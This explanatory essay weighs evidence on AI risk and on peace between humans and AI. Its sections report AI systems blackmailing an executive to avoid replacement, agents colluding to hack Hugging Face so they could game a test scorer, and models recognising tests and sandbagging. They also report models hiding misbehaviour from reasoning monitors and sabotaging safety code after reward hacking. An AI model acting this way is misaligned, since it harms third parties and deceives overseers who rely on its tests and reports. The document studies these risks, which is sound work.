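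Even if few combinations of intelligence and motivation are impossible, that doesn't tell us which goals are likely. Carlsmith notes that high intelligence might still tend to go with certain goals in practice, even if it doesn't have to. According to *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, it is easy to mistake the claim about what is possible for a claim about what is likely. A writer may mean only that few combinations are impossible, while readers think he means that all of them are about equally likely.

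The thesis does refute the idea that any sufficiently intelligent system must be good. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI that developers train to lose at chess. As it gets smarter, it will get better at losing. Learning what people mean by "good" won't by itself make it start trying to win or to spread joy.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) draws a similarly modest conclusion from the thesis. If power helps with most goals, and intelligence doesn't guarantee any particular goal, then before releasing a system we shouldn't be extremely confident that it won't seek power. That is a good reason not to put the risk near zero, but someone could accept it and put the risk at 2% or 90%.

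*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the paperclip story highly unrealistic because it completely separates intelligence from values. In living things the two developed together, since perception, learning and reasoning evolved to pick the actions most likely to maximise an organism's fitness. This is a fair reason to doubt that real minds can combine any ability with any goal. It is less reassuring about AI, because an animal's intelligence serves its own fitness and often makes it more harmful to other species. If an AI's goals grow out of its training in the same way, the risk to humans depends on which goals the training produces.

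### Are most possible goals bad?

Some people estimate which goals a superintelligence is likely to have by counting the possible ones. They argue that only a tiny share of those goals would leave us alive, so unless training strongly favours that share, the superintelligence will probably end up with one of the others.

Carlsmith discusses a narrower version in *Scheming AIs* (2023). A schemer, in his sense, is a system that performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. It could have almost any long-term goal, because behaving well now would help it pursue that goal afterwards, whereas an honest system needs fairly specific goals to perform well. So there are, in a sense, more schemers than honest systems that training could produce.

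Carlsmith prefers what he calls the hazy version of the argument. In this version, there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves real weight unless we have reason to think training avoids it. He put the chance of a schemer at about 25% for a somewhat better-than-human system trained on long, varied, real-world tasks with the basic methods of the time.

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) object that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn. They describe a network trained to add four-digit numbers on 992 of the 100 million possible examples. An enormous number of rules fit those examples, and nearly all of them give wrong answers to other sums. If training picked one of these rules at random, the network would have practically no chance of adding correctly, but networks do learn to add.

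The computer scientist Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed that the bad solutions exist by deliberately producing networks that were almost perfect on their training examples and no better than chance on new ones. Ordinary training avoided these networks, although many were close by, and reached 98.5% accuracy on new examples. Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that we should treat every possibility as equally likely when we have no reason to favour any. Training doesn't treat the two kinds of network equally, so it doesn't matter which kind is more numerous.

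This is a strong objection to counting, but weak evidence that AI won't scheme. A network that has learned the wrong rule for addition will get new sums wrong, but a schemer would do well on new tests because doing well is part of its plan.

Belrose and Pope go further, and say that without the principle of indifference there is very little reason to worry about scheming. They argue that a trained network has no separate compartment that holds a goal, only habits of behaviour, some of which people describe as goals. If that is right, there may be no hidden goals to count. But a habit of seeking power could be just as dangerous as a goal.

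### What should we count?

Even someone who wants to count goals has to decide how to count them. *Counting arguments in AI safety* explains this problem with a puzzle called Bertrand's paradox. A triangle with equal sides sits inside a circle, with its corners touching the edge. If you draw a line across the circle at random, how likely is the line to be longer than a side of the triangle?

The answer depends on how you choose the line, so "at random" has no definite meaning until somebody specifies the method. The answer is 1/3 if you choose the line's two ends at random on the edge of the circle, 1/2 if you choose a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at a right angle to the radius, and 1/4 if you choose the line's midpoint at random from the whole circle.

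Goals raise the same difficulty, because the share that are safe might depend on whether we count possible descriptions of a goal, possible settings of a network's connections, or patterns of behaviour. One commenter replied that safe goals would be rare on almost any count, unless somebody built in a lot of specific information that favoured them. The post's author answered that most of the possible sets of DNA that would produce something as intelligent as a mouse would presumably produce a creature without legs, but evolution gives mice legs anyway. In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges likewise compares counting arguments to the creationist claim that working proteins are too rare to have arisen by chance.

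The commenter may be right about the count, but training builds in specific information. Suppose only one possible goal in a million is safe. If training is 10 million times as likely to produce a given safe goal as a given unsafe one, the system has a 91% chance of being safe. If training is only 100,000 times as likely, the chance is 9%. Both figures assume the same count, so the disagreement is about how strongly training favours safe goals.

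### How wrong can a goal be?

Counting arguments usually treat a goal as either safe or deadly. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, points out that people's values also differ, and that we don't normally consider it a catastrophe when someone else's values shape the future. An AI whose values were slightly off might differ from us no more than we differ from each other. Nobody has measured how close an AI's values can get to ours or how close they need to be.

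Yudkowsky has argued that human values are fragile, because leaving out one of them, such as our dislike of boredom, could ruin the future. Grace answers that a human face is fragile in the same sense, since it looks very wrong without a nose. But a program that has learned from many photographs doesn't leave out the nose, and the mistakes it does make are small. An AI that learned our values from many examples might also make only small mistakes. The reply is good as long as the AI is really learning the values. Grace grants that a scheming AI would be different, since it could imitate our values perfectly while holding almost any others.

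She also questions how single-minded AI will be. A system might tidy a house or run a business well without taking every possible opportunity to do it better. Employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways, and they may want the same from machines. This preference would reduce the danger from most systems, though a competitor might still want a more single-minded one.

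Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* finds a similar gap in the case for instrumental convergence. Bostrom claims that certain things, such as power, would help with a wide range of goals, and that many intelligent agents will therefore probably pursue them. The second claim could be false even if the first is true. For example, stealing a neighbour's savings would help most people with most of their plans, but few people try it.

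*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) adds that pessimists need to show that AI's goals would differ enough from ours to lead to human disempowerment. It also doubts that a superintelligence would understand morality or our instructions only crudely. But a system can understand what people want without wanting it, like Carlsmith's chess player, so this second point is less reassuring than it seems.

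### States, conquerors and jellyfish

We could look for similar cases in the past and see how often they ended badly, instead of imagining possible minds. Forecasters call such a group of cases a reference class. People who compare AI with earlier encounters mostly use three such classes.

| Reference class | What usually happened | How AI may differ |
|---|---|---|
| Trade and disputes between states | Most disputes ended without war | States go on needing each other, and few are overwhelmingly stronger than all the rest |
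| Conquest | The stronger side often took the weaker side's land | Humans build and train AI, and can decide not to use it |
| Humans and other species | We ignored most, made use of some and wiped out others | No other species designed us or could bargain with us |

The third class again raises the problem of what to count. An optimist can say that we leave plankton alone, keep out of the way of jellyfish and protect bees because they pollinate our crops. Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves wander among their young, perhaps because the wolves keep other predators away. Disaster looks rare if we count every species we have ever met, but much more common if we count only those that lived on land we wanted or that threatened us.

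AI's strength could change the odds even if it makes it easier to avoid others or cooperate with them, as well as to destroy them. An optimist might argue that the odds stay the same because all three become easier, but nothing guarantees that they become easier by the same amount. People with rifles, for example, had less reason to keep away from bears than people with spears did.

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* argues that Yudkowsky and Soares rely on a comparison with human evolution, a reference class with one member, and offer no theory that data could refute. Much the same objection applies to optimists who compare AI to a trading partner or a bee.

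Averaging the classes doesn't help much, because the result depends heavily on the weights. Suppose, for illustration, that cases like trade end in disaster 5% of the time, cases like conquest 70%, and cases like our dealings with other species 20%. Weights of 60%, 20% and 20% give a risk of 21%, and swapping the first two weights raises it to 47%. Choosing the weights requires judging how strong AI will be, whether it will need us and whether it will care about us, which are judgments that the past cases were supposed to replace.

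### What do experts and forecasters expect?

Surveys at least show how opinions are distributed. In late 2023, the research project AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. Some estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and their median answer was 5%. Others estimated the probability that humans' inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome, and their median answer was 10%.

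Losing control of AI is only one way in which AI could cause that outcome, so the second probability can't be higher than the first. Tversky and Kahneman found a similar mistake among professional forecasters in 1982. Changing a few words doubled the median, so the survey is better evidence that many researchers take the danger seriously than that the risk is 5% or 10%.

The people who answer may also be unrepresentative. Carlsmith admits that the people he talks to most about these risks are heavily selected for being worried about them. AI researchers in general may be inclined to worry too little, since few people like to think that their work could end in disaster.

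The Forecasting Research Institute tried a different approach in a 2022 tournament. It had specialists and superforecasters, people with an excellent record on shorter-term questions, argue over their predictions for months, but the two groups hardly converged. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI specialist gave 3%. For an AI catastrophe that killed at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the figures were about 2% and 12%. The tournament defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people surviving, so these questions leave out a future in which billions of people survive without any power. The AI Impacts survey included such a future, which may explain part of the difference between its results and the tournament's.

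Both groups underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave 8.6%. AI systems reached it in July 2025, so low estimates of risk that depended on slow progress deserve less weight. But faster progress doesn't show that AI will be hostile, and the institute found that the participants with the best short-term forecasts were as worried about extinction as the rest.

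Nobody has a track record of forecasting extinction itself. If people are still alive in 2100, that will be consistent with an extinction forecast of 0.38%, 3% or even 30%.

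## What does the conduct of today's AI systems show?

Forecasts of how AI will treat people can at least draw on how it treats them now. Hundreds of millions of people use AI systems for work, advice and company, and the systems usually do roughly what their users want. An optimist might argue that peace between humans and AI can't be so hard to achieve, since we seem to have it already.

Today's AI systems may behave peacefully because they have little choice. In early 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, studied the most capable internal systems at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* concluded that AI agents, which carry out tasks using tools such as a web browser, plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small operations of their own without permission. But they couldn't have kept those operations going if people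 had tried hard to shut them down. A system that people can stop in this way has reason to behave peacefully whatever its goals.

### What developers find in their tests

Developers deliberately test their models in situations that might prompt bad behaviour. *Automated Behavioral Audit* describes Anthropic's broadest test of this kind, in which one AI model investigates another. The investigator can pose as a user, fake the results of the other model's actions, and rewind a conversation to try something else. Each new model goes through 2,300 sessions based on about 1,150 written scenarios, and a third model scores it on roughly 30 kinds of behaviour.

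The results in 2026 were mostly good. Anthropic called Claude Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far "by a significant margin" in the model's system card, the document a developer publishes about its tests (quoted in *Section 4a*). In July, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 described that model as the most aligned yet on the audit.

But the improvement hasn't been steady. In June, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 behaved only about as well as the earlier Opus 4.8 and took some reckless actions that it recognized as out of bounds. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reported slightly worse audit results than Opus 5's. Anthropic also raised its misalignment risk rating from "very low" to "low" after companies disclosed some real incidents. The rating was still "low" for Mythos 5.2 in November, and Mowshowitz tentatively agreed with it in *Fable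 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

A model can behave better than its predecessor and still be more dangerous. Anthropic said that Mythos Preview, its best-aligned model at the time, probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any model it had released, because a more capable model can do more harm when it acts badly. If a new model misbehaves a tenth as often as the old one but does a hundred times as much damage each time, the expected damage is ten times as high.

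Tests before release can also miss important behaviour. According to IST's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review before letting Mythos Preview work more widely as an agent inside the company. The most worrying behaviour appeared only afterwards, when staff were monitoring the model's real work.

### Would a threatened AI blackmail someone?

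The best-known test of this kind is Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, which Lynch and colleagues published in June 2025. They gave 16 models from several developers control of an invented company's email account. In one scenario, the model read that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96% of trials, GPT-4.1 in 80% and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

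This is roughly what instrumental convergence predicts. But the researchers designed the scenario to give the model few other options, and they knew of no case of such blackmail in real use. The percentages show that the behaviour was easy to provoke, but they don't show that it was common.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, published in 2026, Anthropic reported that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, had resorted to blackmail in this test. That large improvement within a few months counts against the idea that any capable system will fight replacement by whatever means it has. It is less clear that the newer models would behave as well in a situation their developers hadn't thought of.

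### Prisoner's dilemmas with chatbots

If peace depends on self-interest, it matters whether AI systems cooperate when cooperating benefits them. Researchers have tested this by having language models play simple games for points.

In *Playing Repeated Games with Large Language Models* (2025), Akata and colleagues had models play ten-round games against each other. GPT-4 did well in games like the prisoner's dilemma, but if its partner defected once, it defected for the rest of the game. It became more forgiving when the researchers told it that the other player might make mistakes. In the earlier trade model, an AI this unforgiving could turn one misunderstanding into a permanent war.

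AI systems of broadly similar ability can have quite different habits of cooperation. In 2025, Payne and Alloui-Cros ran tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma and varied the chance that each round would be the last. Google's models exploited partners that cooperated too readily, and defected more when the game was likely to end soon. OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when that lowered their scores, and Anthropic's was the most willing to resume cooperation after a partner defected.

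More reasoning doesn't necessarily make a model more cooperative. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado gave models points they could keep or put into a shared pool that benefited everyone. GPT-4o shared in 96% of cases, but o1, which reasons at length before answering, shared in only 20%. In 2026 Payne had three newer models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises, and at least one side used nuclear weapons in about 95% of them.

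These games are weak evidence about a future peace. The models were trained on a great deal of text about prisoner's dilemmas and nuclear strategy, so they may have been acting out what a player in such games is supposed to do. The points were also worth nothing to them outside the game. But the experiments do undermine any general claim that intelligence will make AI cooperate or make it defect.

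### What happened at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents acted against people's interests in the real world. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in a test of hacking ability. Each was supposed to work alone, but some had impossible tasks. While looking for a way to pass anyway, agents found that they could message each other. Over the next few days, about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and gained access to some of its private records. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI didn't know about the attack while it was going on.

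Two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) includes an analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and most of them had several reasons for joining.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
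|---|---|
| Learning about the system that scored the test, or getting access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Getting shared tools or login details | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Doing a job that another agent had assigned | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to hack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Understanding the scorer was the main motive for about 60 of the 100. AI systems made these classifications, and METR didn't have time to check them closely, but the overall picture is fairly clear. The agents were trying to get a passing mark. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the right answers, but they expected the scorer to also check whether they had obtained them honestly, a check OpenAI had never set up.

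The agents broke into another company's computers just because they thought something useful might be inside. They weren't trying to harm people or take power for its own sake, and they seldom reasoned about deceiving humans. That is a fair point for optimists, but it doesn't answer MIRI's argument, which never depended on AI being hostile.

They also knew that they were breaking the rules. One agent reasoned that the attack was outside its task, then added: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another refused to take part. A third persuaded a colleague not to email a researcher from a hacked system, because it considered this manipulation. But such concerns rarely changed what the agents did. METR found at most six that considered telling a human what was going on, and none of them did.

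The incident also shows how misleading an average can be. Only 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents used the message board during these days, so most had no part in the attack. But of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined it. Someone who looked at all the agents would have seen mostly acceptable conduct and had little idea what nearly all of them would do after several hours on the board.

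The agents were generous towards each other. Some gave up their own chance of passing so that others could learn how the scorer worked. METR noticed no agents free-riding on the others' work, and the agents seldom traded favours explicitly. This makes Salib and Goldstein's assumption that copies of a system might act together look more realistic. But the agents' cooperation went against humans' interests, so it doesn't support the case for peace.

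We don't know how far we can generalise from these agents. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the main model as an internal research prototype that the company never intended to release. Greenblatt (2026), summarising the investigation, attributes roughly 5% of the activity to another model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The investigators couldn't run the prototype themselves, and their agreement with OpenAI didn't cover how training had produced the behaviour or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

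Other AI systems have cheated in similar ways. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Anthropic has described agents escaping their test environments to cheat on tasks, and that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies.

### How much is one good act worth?

Suppose there are two kinds of AI system. One is well disposed towards people. The other isn't, but it would gain nothing by acting against them now. The first behaves well in 99.9% of the cases people observe, and the second in 99%. One good act then favours the well-disposed kind by a factor of

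0.999 / 0.99 ≈ 1.009.

Someone who thought the two kinds equally likely would move from 50% to 50.2%.

A bad act is much stronger evidence than a good one. An ill-disposed system is ten times as likely as a well-disposed one to commit a bad act, so it would take about 254 independent good acts to offset a single bad one.

People have seen far more than 254 good acts, but how much the extra acts count depends on whether they are independent of one another. If they are, 1,000 in a row would favour the well-disposed kind by a factor of about 8,500, which would nearly settle the matter. The acts would be independent if the 99% arose because each ill-disposed system misbehaved at random in 1% of cases. But the 99% could also arise because 1% of ill-disposed systems always behave badly, while the rest always behave well until they have something to gain. The first good act would then rule out the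 systems that always behave badly, and later ones would add no evidence.

| Good acts in a row by one system | Chance it is well disposed, if slips are random | Chance it is well disposed, if each system is consistent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.2% | 50.2% |
| 100 | 71% | 50.2% |
| 1,000 | 99.99% | 50.2% |

The truth is presumably somewhere between the last two columns. Copies of a model share the same trained network, so a million pleasant conversations with it give us much less evidence about its character than a million independent observations would. The same problem applies to the evidence for pessimism. The 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face were mostly copies of one model in one situation, so we can't count them as 700 independent observations.

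The good conduct of today's AI systems is strong evidence against a cruder worry, that AI trained by present methods would be openly hostile or out of control from the start. If such a system misbehaved in half of all cases, a well-disposed system would be about 1,000 times as likely to behave well in ten independent cases. Soares and others at MIRI instead fear a system that behaves well while it is weak, and they expected today's chatbots to be helpful.

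To tell the two kinds apart, we would have to watch a system when it thinks it could gain by acting against us. Developers try to create this situation in tests, but the tests work only if the system doesn't realise it is being tested.

### Can AI systems tell when people are testing them?

AI models can often tell when they are being tested. In Anthropic's blackmail experiment, Claude Opus 4 sometimes wrote in its reasoning whether it thought the scenario was real. It blackmailed in about 55% of the trials where it said the scenario was real and 6.5% of those where it said it was a test. Because these were the model's own guesses, the comparison doesn't prove that suspecting a test caused the better behaviour, but it suggests it may have.

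Newer models seem to be more suspicious that they are being tested. Anthropic looks for signs inside a model that it is treating a situation as a test and letting this affect an important choice. It found such signs in 32% of audit sessions with Opus 5, 35% with Mythos 5.1, 36% with Opus 5.5 and 43% with Mythos 5.2. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the source of these figures, complains that Anthropic doesn't say how much the awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The complaint is reasonable, because a model that would have acted the same way anyway is no cause for concern, and Anthropic tells its models to behave consistently whether or not they think someone is testing them.

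Other developers have the same problem. *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, a 2026 LessWrong post, describes tests of Meta's Muse Spark by Apollo Research, which checks models for deception. The model named Apollo and METR in its reasoning and called the scenarios "classic alignment honeypots". It still took some covert actions and deliberately underperformed so that Meta would keep using it.

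Models' awareness of being tested is also hard to train away. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo describes an experiment in which researchers removed every training example that mentioned being tested. The model's awareness still rose, even though the training run was small. He expects the same to happen to anyone who trains modern models by reinforcement learning, which rewards models for doing well at tasks.

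Whether awareness of being tested changes conduct seems to vary from model to model. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signals that go with suspecting a test, Mythos Preview behaved slightly worse, and deception rose more in Opus 4.7 than it had in earlier models. *Eval-related prompt cues predicted refusal shifts*, an individual researcher's study of 32,000 runs of six models, found that labelling a prompt as a test or as real use predicted how often a model refused a request more reliably than what the model wrote about being tested. Reading a model's reasoning therefore isn't enough to judge whether it suspects a test.

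We can work out how much a test is weakened when a system can recognize it. Suppose a test tempts systems to misbehave, and a well-disposed system passes it 99% of the time. An ill-disposed system passes half the time if it doesn't recognize the test, but 99% of the time if it does.

| Chance that an ill-disposed system recognises the test | Factor by which a pass favours the well-disposed kind |
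|---|---|
| 0% | 1.98 |
| 50% | 1.33 |
| 90% | 1.05 |

A test that was worth a good deal when models were naive is worth very little if an ill-disposed model usually recognises it.

But the Hugging Face agents behaved badly even though they knew they were in a test. They were thinking about how to satisfy an automatic scorer, and apparently not about how their conduct would look to the people running the test. Knowing about a test makes a model behave better only if the model thinks the test measures good behaviour.

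### Does training give AI a character?

Optimists can reply that the ill-disposed system in the calculation, which waits for its chance, may be very rare. Training rewards a model for being helpful and honest in a very wide range of situations. If Belrose and Pope are right that this produces habits of behaviour instead of a hidden goal, then a model that behaves well has acquired a good disposition, much as a person might. Models have also continued to behave well, on the whole, while becoming far more capable.

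Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* describes a model that misbehaved in 22% of trials. Training it on examples of good behaviour in similar situations reduced the rate only to 15%. When the examples also included the ethical reasoning behind the behaviour, the rate fell to 3%, so the explanations evidently taught the model something it hadn't learned from imitation alone.

OpenAI and Apollo trained the model o3 not to break rules covertly. According to Longterm Wiki, its rate of covert actions in tests fell from 13% to 0.4%, while the rate at which it recognised tests rose from 2.3% to 4.5%. That rise looks too small to explain a fall of more than 12 percentage points. But if models can suspect a test without writing it down, awareness may have contributed more to the fall than the measured rates indicate.

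Other training has taught models to hide their misbehaviour. Lo and Zhao cite a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues, who penalised reasoning models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models kept misbehaving but stopped writing about it.

Training can spread bad habits as well as good ones. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking* (November 2025), Anthropic researchers let a model learn to cheat on programming tasks. The model then misbehaved in ways nobody had trained it to, and tried to sabotage code for safety research in 12% of trials. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting prevented most of the wider misbehaviour, presumably because the training no longer gave it a self-image as a cheat.

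This is good evidence that training shapes something like character, and the optimists are right to insist on it. But how good that character is depends on the training, and developers also train models to keep going until they succeed. OpenAI called the prototype behind the Hugging Face attack the "highly-persistent internal model", and its persistence would have been a virtue if its tasks had been possible.

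The claim that conduct has held as models improved is also true only for models weak enough for people to shut down, since this record includes no others. None of these models had to choose between peace with humans and winning a conflict against them. If training has made a model's character robust, that character might last even when people can no longer shut the model down. The best evidence for this would be a system that kept behaving well when it believed it could gain from misbehaving and get away with it. Most of the agents on the message board failed a small version of that test.

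## What evidence would show that the risk is small?

If a system behaved well when it thought it could get away with misbehaving, that would be reassuring, but some risk would remain. So anyone who says the risk is small has to say how small and over what period.

### How small is small enough?

Other dangerous industries have numerical limits on risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the figures below for aviation and nuclear power, and a LessWrong post, *Upper bounds on tolerable risk*, gives the figure for bridges.

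| Danger | Limit |
|---|---|
| A failure that stops a US aircraft from flying on and landing safely | 1 in a billion per flight-hour |
| Death of a member of the public from a UK nuclear plant: "unacceptable" above | 1 in 10,000 per year |
| The same danger: "broadly acceptable" below | 1 in a million per year |
| Failure of a US bridge, averaged over a 75-year life | About 1 in 320,000 per year |

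It isn't obvious how to apply such limits to AI. Extinction would kill everybody, so each person's chance of dying that way equals the chance of extinction. Under the UK nuclear limit for individuals, a yearly extinction risk above 1 in 10,000 would be unacceptable.

We could also base the acceptable risk on the number of deaths. In MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025), an engineer most familiar with the oil and gas industry says that the largest single risk companies routinely accept is very roughly a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of one death. If 8 billion deaths had to be 8 billion times less likely than one death, the limit for extinction would be about 1 in 80 trillion per year. Nobody could show that any technology meets that standard.

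Many estimates of the risk from AI exceed even the more lenient limit. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI specialist put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, or about 1 in 2,600 per year if spread evenly. The median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, or about 1 in 20,000 per year, which is within the limit but about 50 times the level that the UK regulator calls broadly acceptable.

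The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* reports that some experts doubted that limits like these suit AI. AI systems are new, keep changing and have many uses, so there is little data on accidents. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people started discussing limits for it. So a society can choose a limit early, but the limit is of little use until someone can estimate the risk.

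AI developers mostly set risk limits by what a model can do instead of by how likely it is to cause harm. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to say when severe risks from their models would be intolerable, but they could define this either way. Koessler and colleagues think limits based on capabilities are sensible for now, because estimates of the risk are so unreliable, but they want companies to choose an acceptable risk first and use it to decide which capabilities are too dangerous. The European Union's AI Act requires safety measures in proportion to the severity and probability of the risks, but doesn't set a numerical limit.

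Developers also have an interest in finding that the risk is small. According to *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), they may underestimate risks, intentionally or not, to stay below a limit. CFG finds that government agencies commonly set the acceptable level of risk in nuclear energy, aviation, food and pharmaceuticals.

### How small risks add up

If the yearly risk is p, the chance of at least one disaster in n years is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

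| Yearly risk | Risk over 100 years | Risk over 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 99.996% |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 9.5% |
| 0.0001% | 0.01% | 0.1% |

The yearly limit of 1 in 10,000 therefore allows about a 1% chance of disaster per century. Any constant yearly risk, however small, makes disaster almost certain eventually. Since coexistence has to last, the yearly risk needs to keep falling.

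Suppose the annual risk is 1% for the first decade and halves every decade after that. The total risk over a century is about 18%, and later centuries add almost nothing. So a dangerous start doesn't rule out a lasting peace if something keeps reducing the risk.

Cappelen and colleagues doubt that the risk would fall so smoothly. They expect new capabilities to get ahead of safety methods from time to time, even if better AI also improves those methods. If there were no risk in 99 years of every century and a 5% risk in the remaining year, the total risk over 1,000 years would be about 40%. They also suspect that developers with safety to spare would give up a little control to build much more powerful AI.

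### What tests can prove

Suppose a system never fails in n independent trials. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance is about 5% when p is 3/n and smaller when p is higher, so 3/n is called the 95% upper bound on the failure rate.

After 10,000 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.03%. The system may never fail, but the result is also compatible with 300 failures in a million uses.

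Airlines would have to fly an aircraft for 3 billion hours without a failure to show by testing alone that it meets the limit of one failure in a billion hours. That would take one plane about 340,000 years. Engineers can show it faster by reasoning about the parts. If three independent systems each fail once in 1,000 hours, all three will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. This works only if the failures are independent. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) warn in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that several checks on an AI system may fail together if they share a model, a source of data or a mistaken assumption.

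Testers also have to notice the failures, and if they catch only half of them, the bound doubles. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a search of about 141,000 records of security tests, which found three cases in which Claude had broken into real outside systems. A fourth turned up in records that Anthropic had overlooked. Anthropic then screened 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious.

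The wider search is reassuring, although an AI did much of the checking. But the 481 million records aren't all independent trials. All four break-ins happened in tests from the same outside company, which had connected Claude to the internet by mistake after telling it that it was in a simulation. Even an enormous search could have found nothing if it had left out those tests.

The bound also applies only while a system's uses resemble its trials. Suppose a system attacks people whenever it has a realistic opportunity to succeed, and one use in 100,000 offers such an opportunity. If testers draw 10,000 trials from ordinary use, there is about a 90% chance that none will offer one, so the system will probably pass. In ordinary use it will attack about 10 times in a million uses, well within the bound of 300. But if people later give it so much power that one use in ten offers an opportunity,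 it will attack about 100,000 times in a million uses.

A system that recognises tests causes a similar problem. If it recognises 99% of the 10,000 trials and behaves well in all of those, only the other 100 show how it behaves when it doesn't recognise a test, and the bound rises from 0.03% to 3%. If it recognises every trial, the trials give no bound.

Testers can't count the event they fear most, because nobody can give an AI system 10,000 real chances to overthrow humanity. Instead, they have to look for smaller misdeeds and argue about what those would lead to.

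### Three ways to argue that a system is safe

That argument is the job of a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptably low in a stated use. Safety cases for AI rely on three main claims:

- The system can't do the harm (an inability argument).
- People or software would stop it (a control argument).
- It could do the harm but wouldn't (a trustworthiness argument).

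*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) predicts that inability and control arguments will fail for sufficiently advanced systems. An inability argument fails once the system gains the dangerous ability. A control argument usually depends on a red team, a group that attacks the safeguards to see whether they hold. If the system is as good at this as human experts, it may find an attack that the red team missed. Only a trustworthiness argument can then show that the system is safe, and only that kind of argument could support peace with AI stronger than we are.

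An inability argument can fail even earlier. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) lists the objections to one safety case and marks the unanswered ones. The objections include that a model might use strategies no human would think of, or recognise a test and hide what it can do. According to the paper, there is a strong case for dropping the inability argument and relying mainly on control.

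A control argument assumes the worst about a system's goals, so it doesn't matter much whether the system is pretending to be friendly. But the argument holds only while the safeguards are working. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap, from May 2025 to April 2026, in filters meant to stop a model from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Those filters guard against people misusing AI, but safeguards against AI itself could lapse in the same way, and a hostile system might notice the lapse before its owners did.

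### What Anthropic claims about its models

In October 2025, Anthropic published a trial version of such a case, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues). The report estimated a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a catastrophe.

The February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 used all three kinds of argument. Anthropic believed that the model had no dangerous, coherent goals and that it wasn't good enough at deception to invalidate the evidence. The company also relied on monitoring and security controls, and again rated the risk "very low but not negligible".

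One of the main claims in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is that severe hidden misalignment across most situations is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports this with its experience of earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, an examination of how it trained the current models, and tests of those models. It thinks two of these four, taken alone, make such misalignment only "somewhat unlikely".

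Several weak pieces of evidence can add up to strong evidence if they are independent. Suppose a model is equally likely to be safe or to have hidden misalignment, and it passes four independent checks, each favouring safety by a factor of 3. Together they favour it by a factor of 81, which cuts the chance of hidden misalignment from 50% to about 1.2%. But if one flaw, such as a model's ability to recognise tests, would let a misaligned model pass all four checks, together they may be no stronger evidence than one check, which would cut the chance only to 25%. Anthropic's report lists as a limitation the possibility that its models recognise more tests than the company believes.

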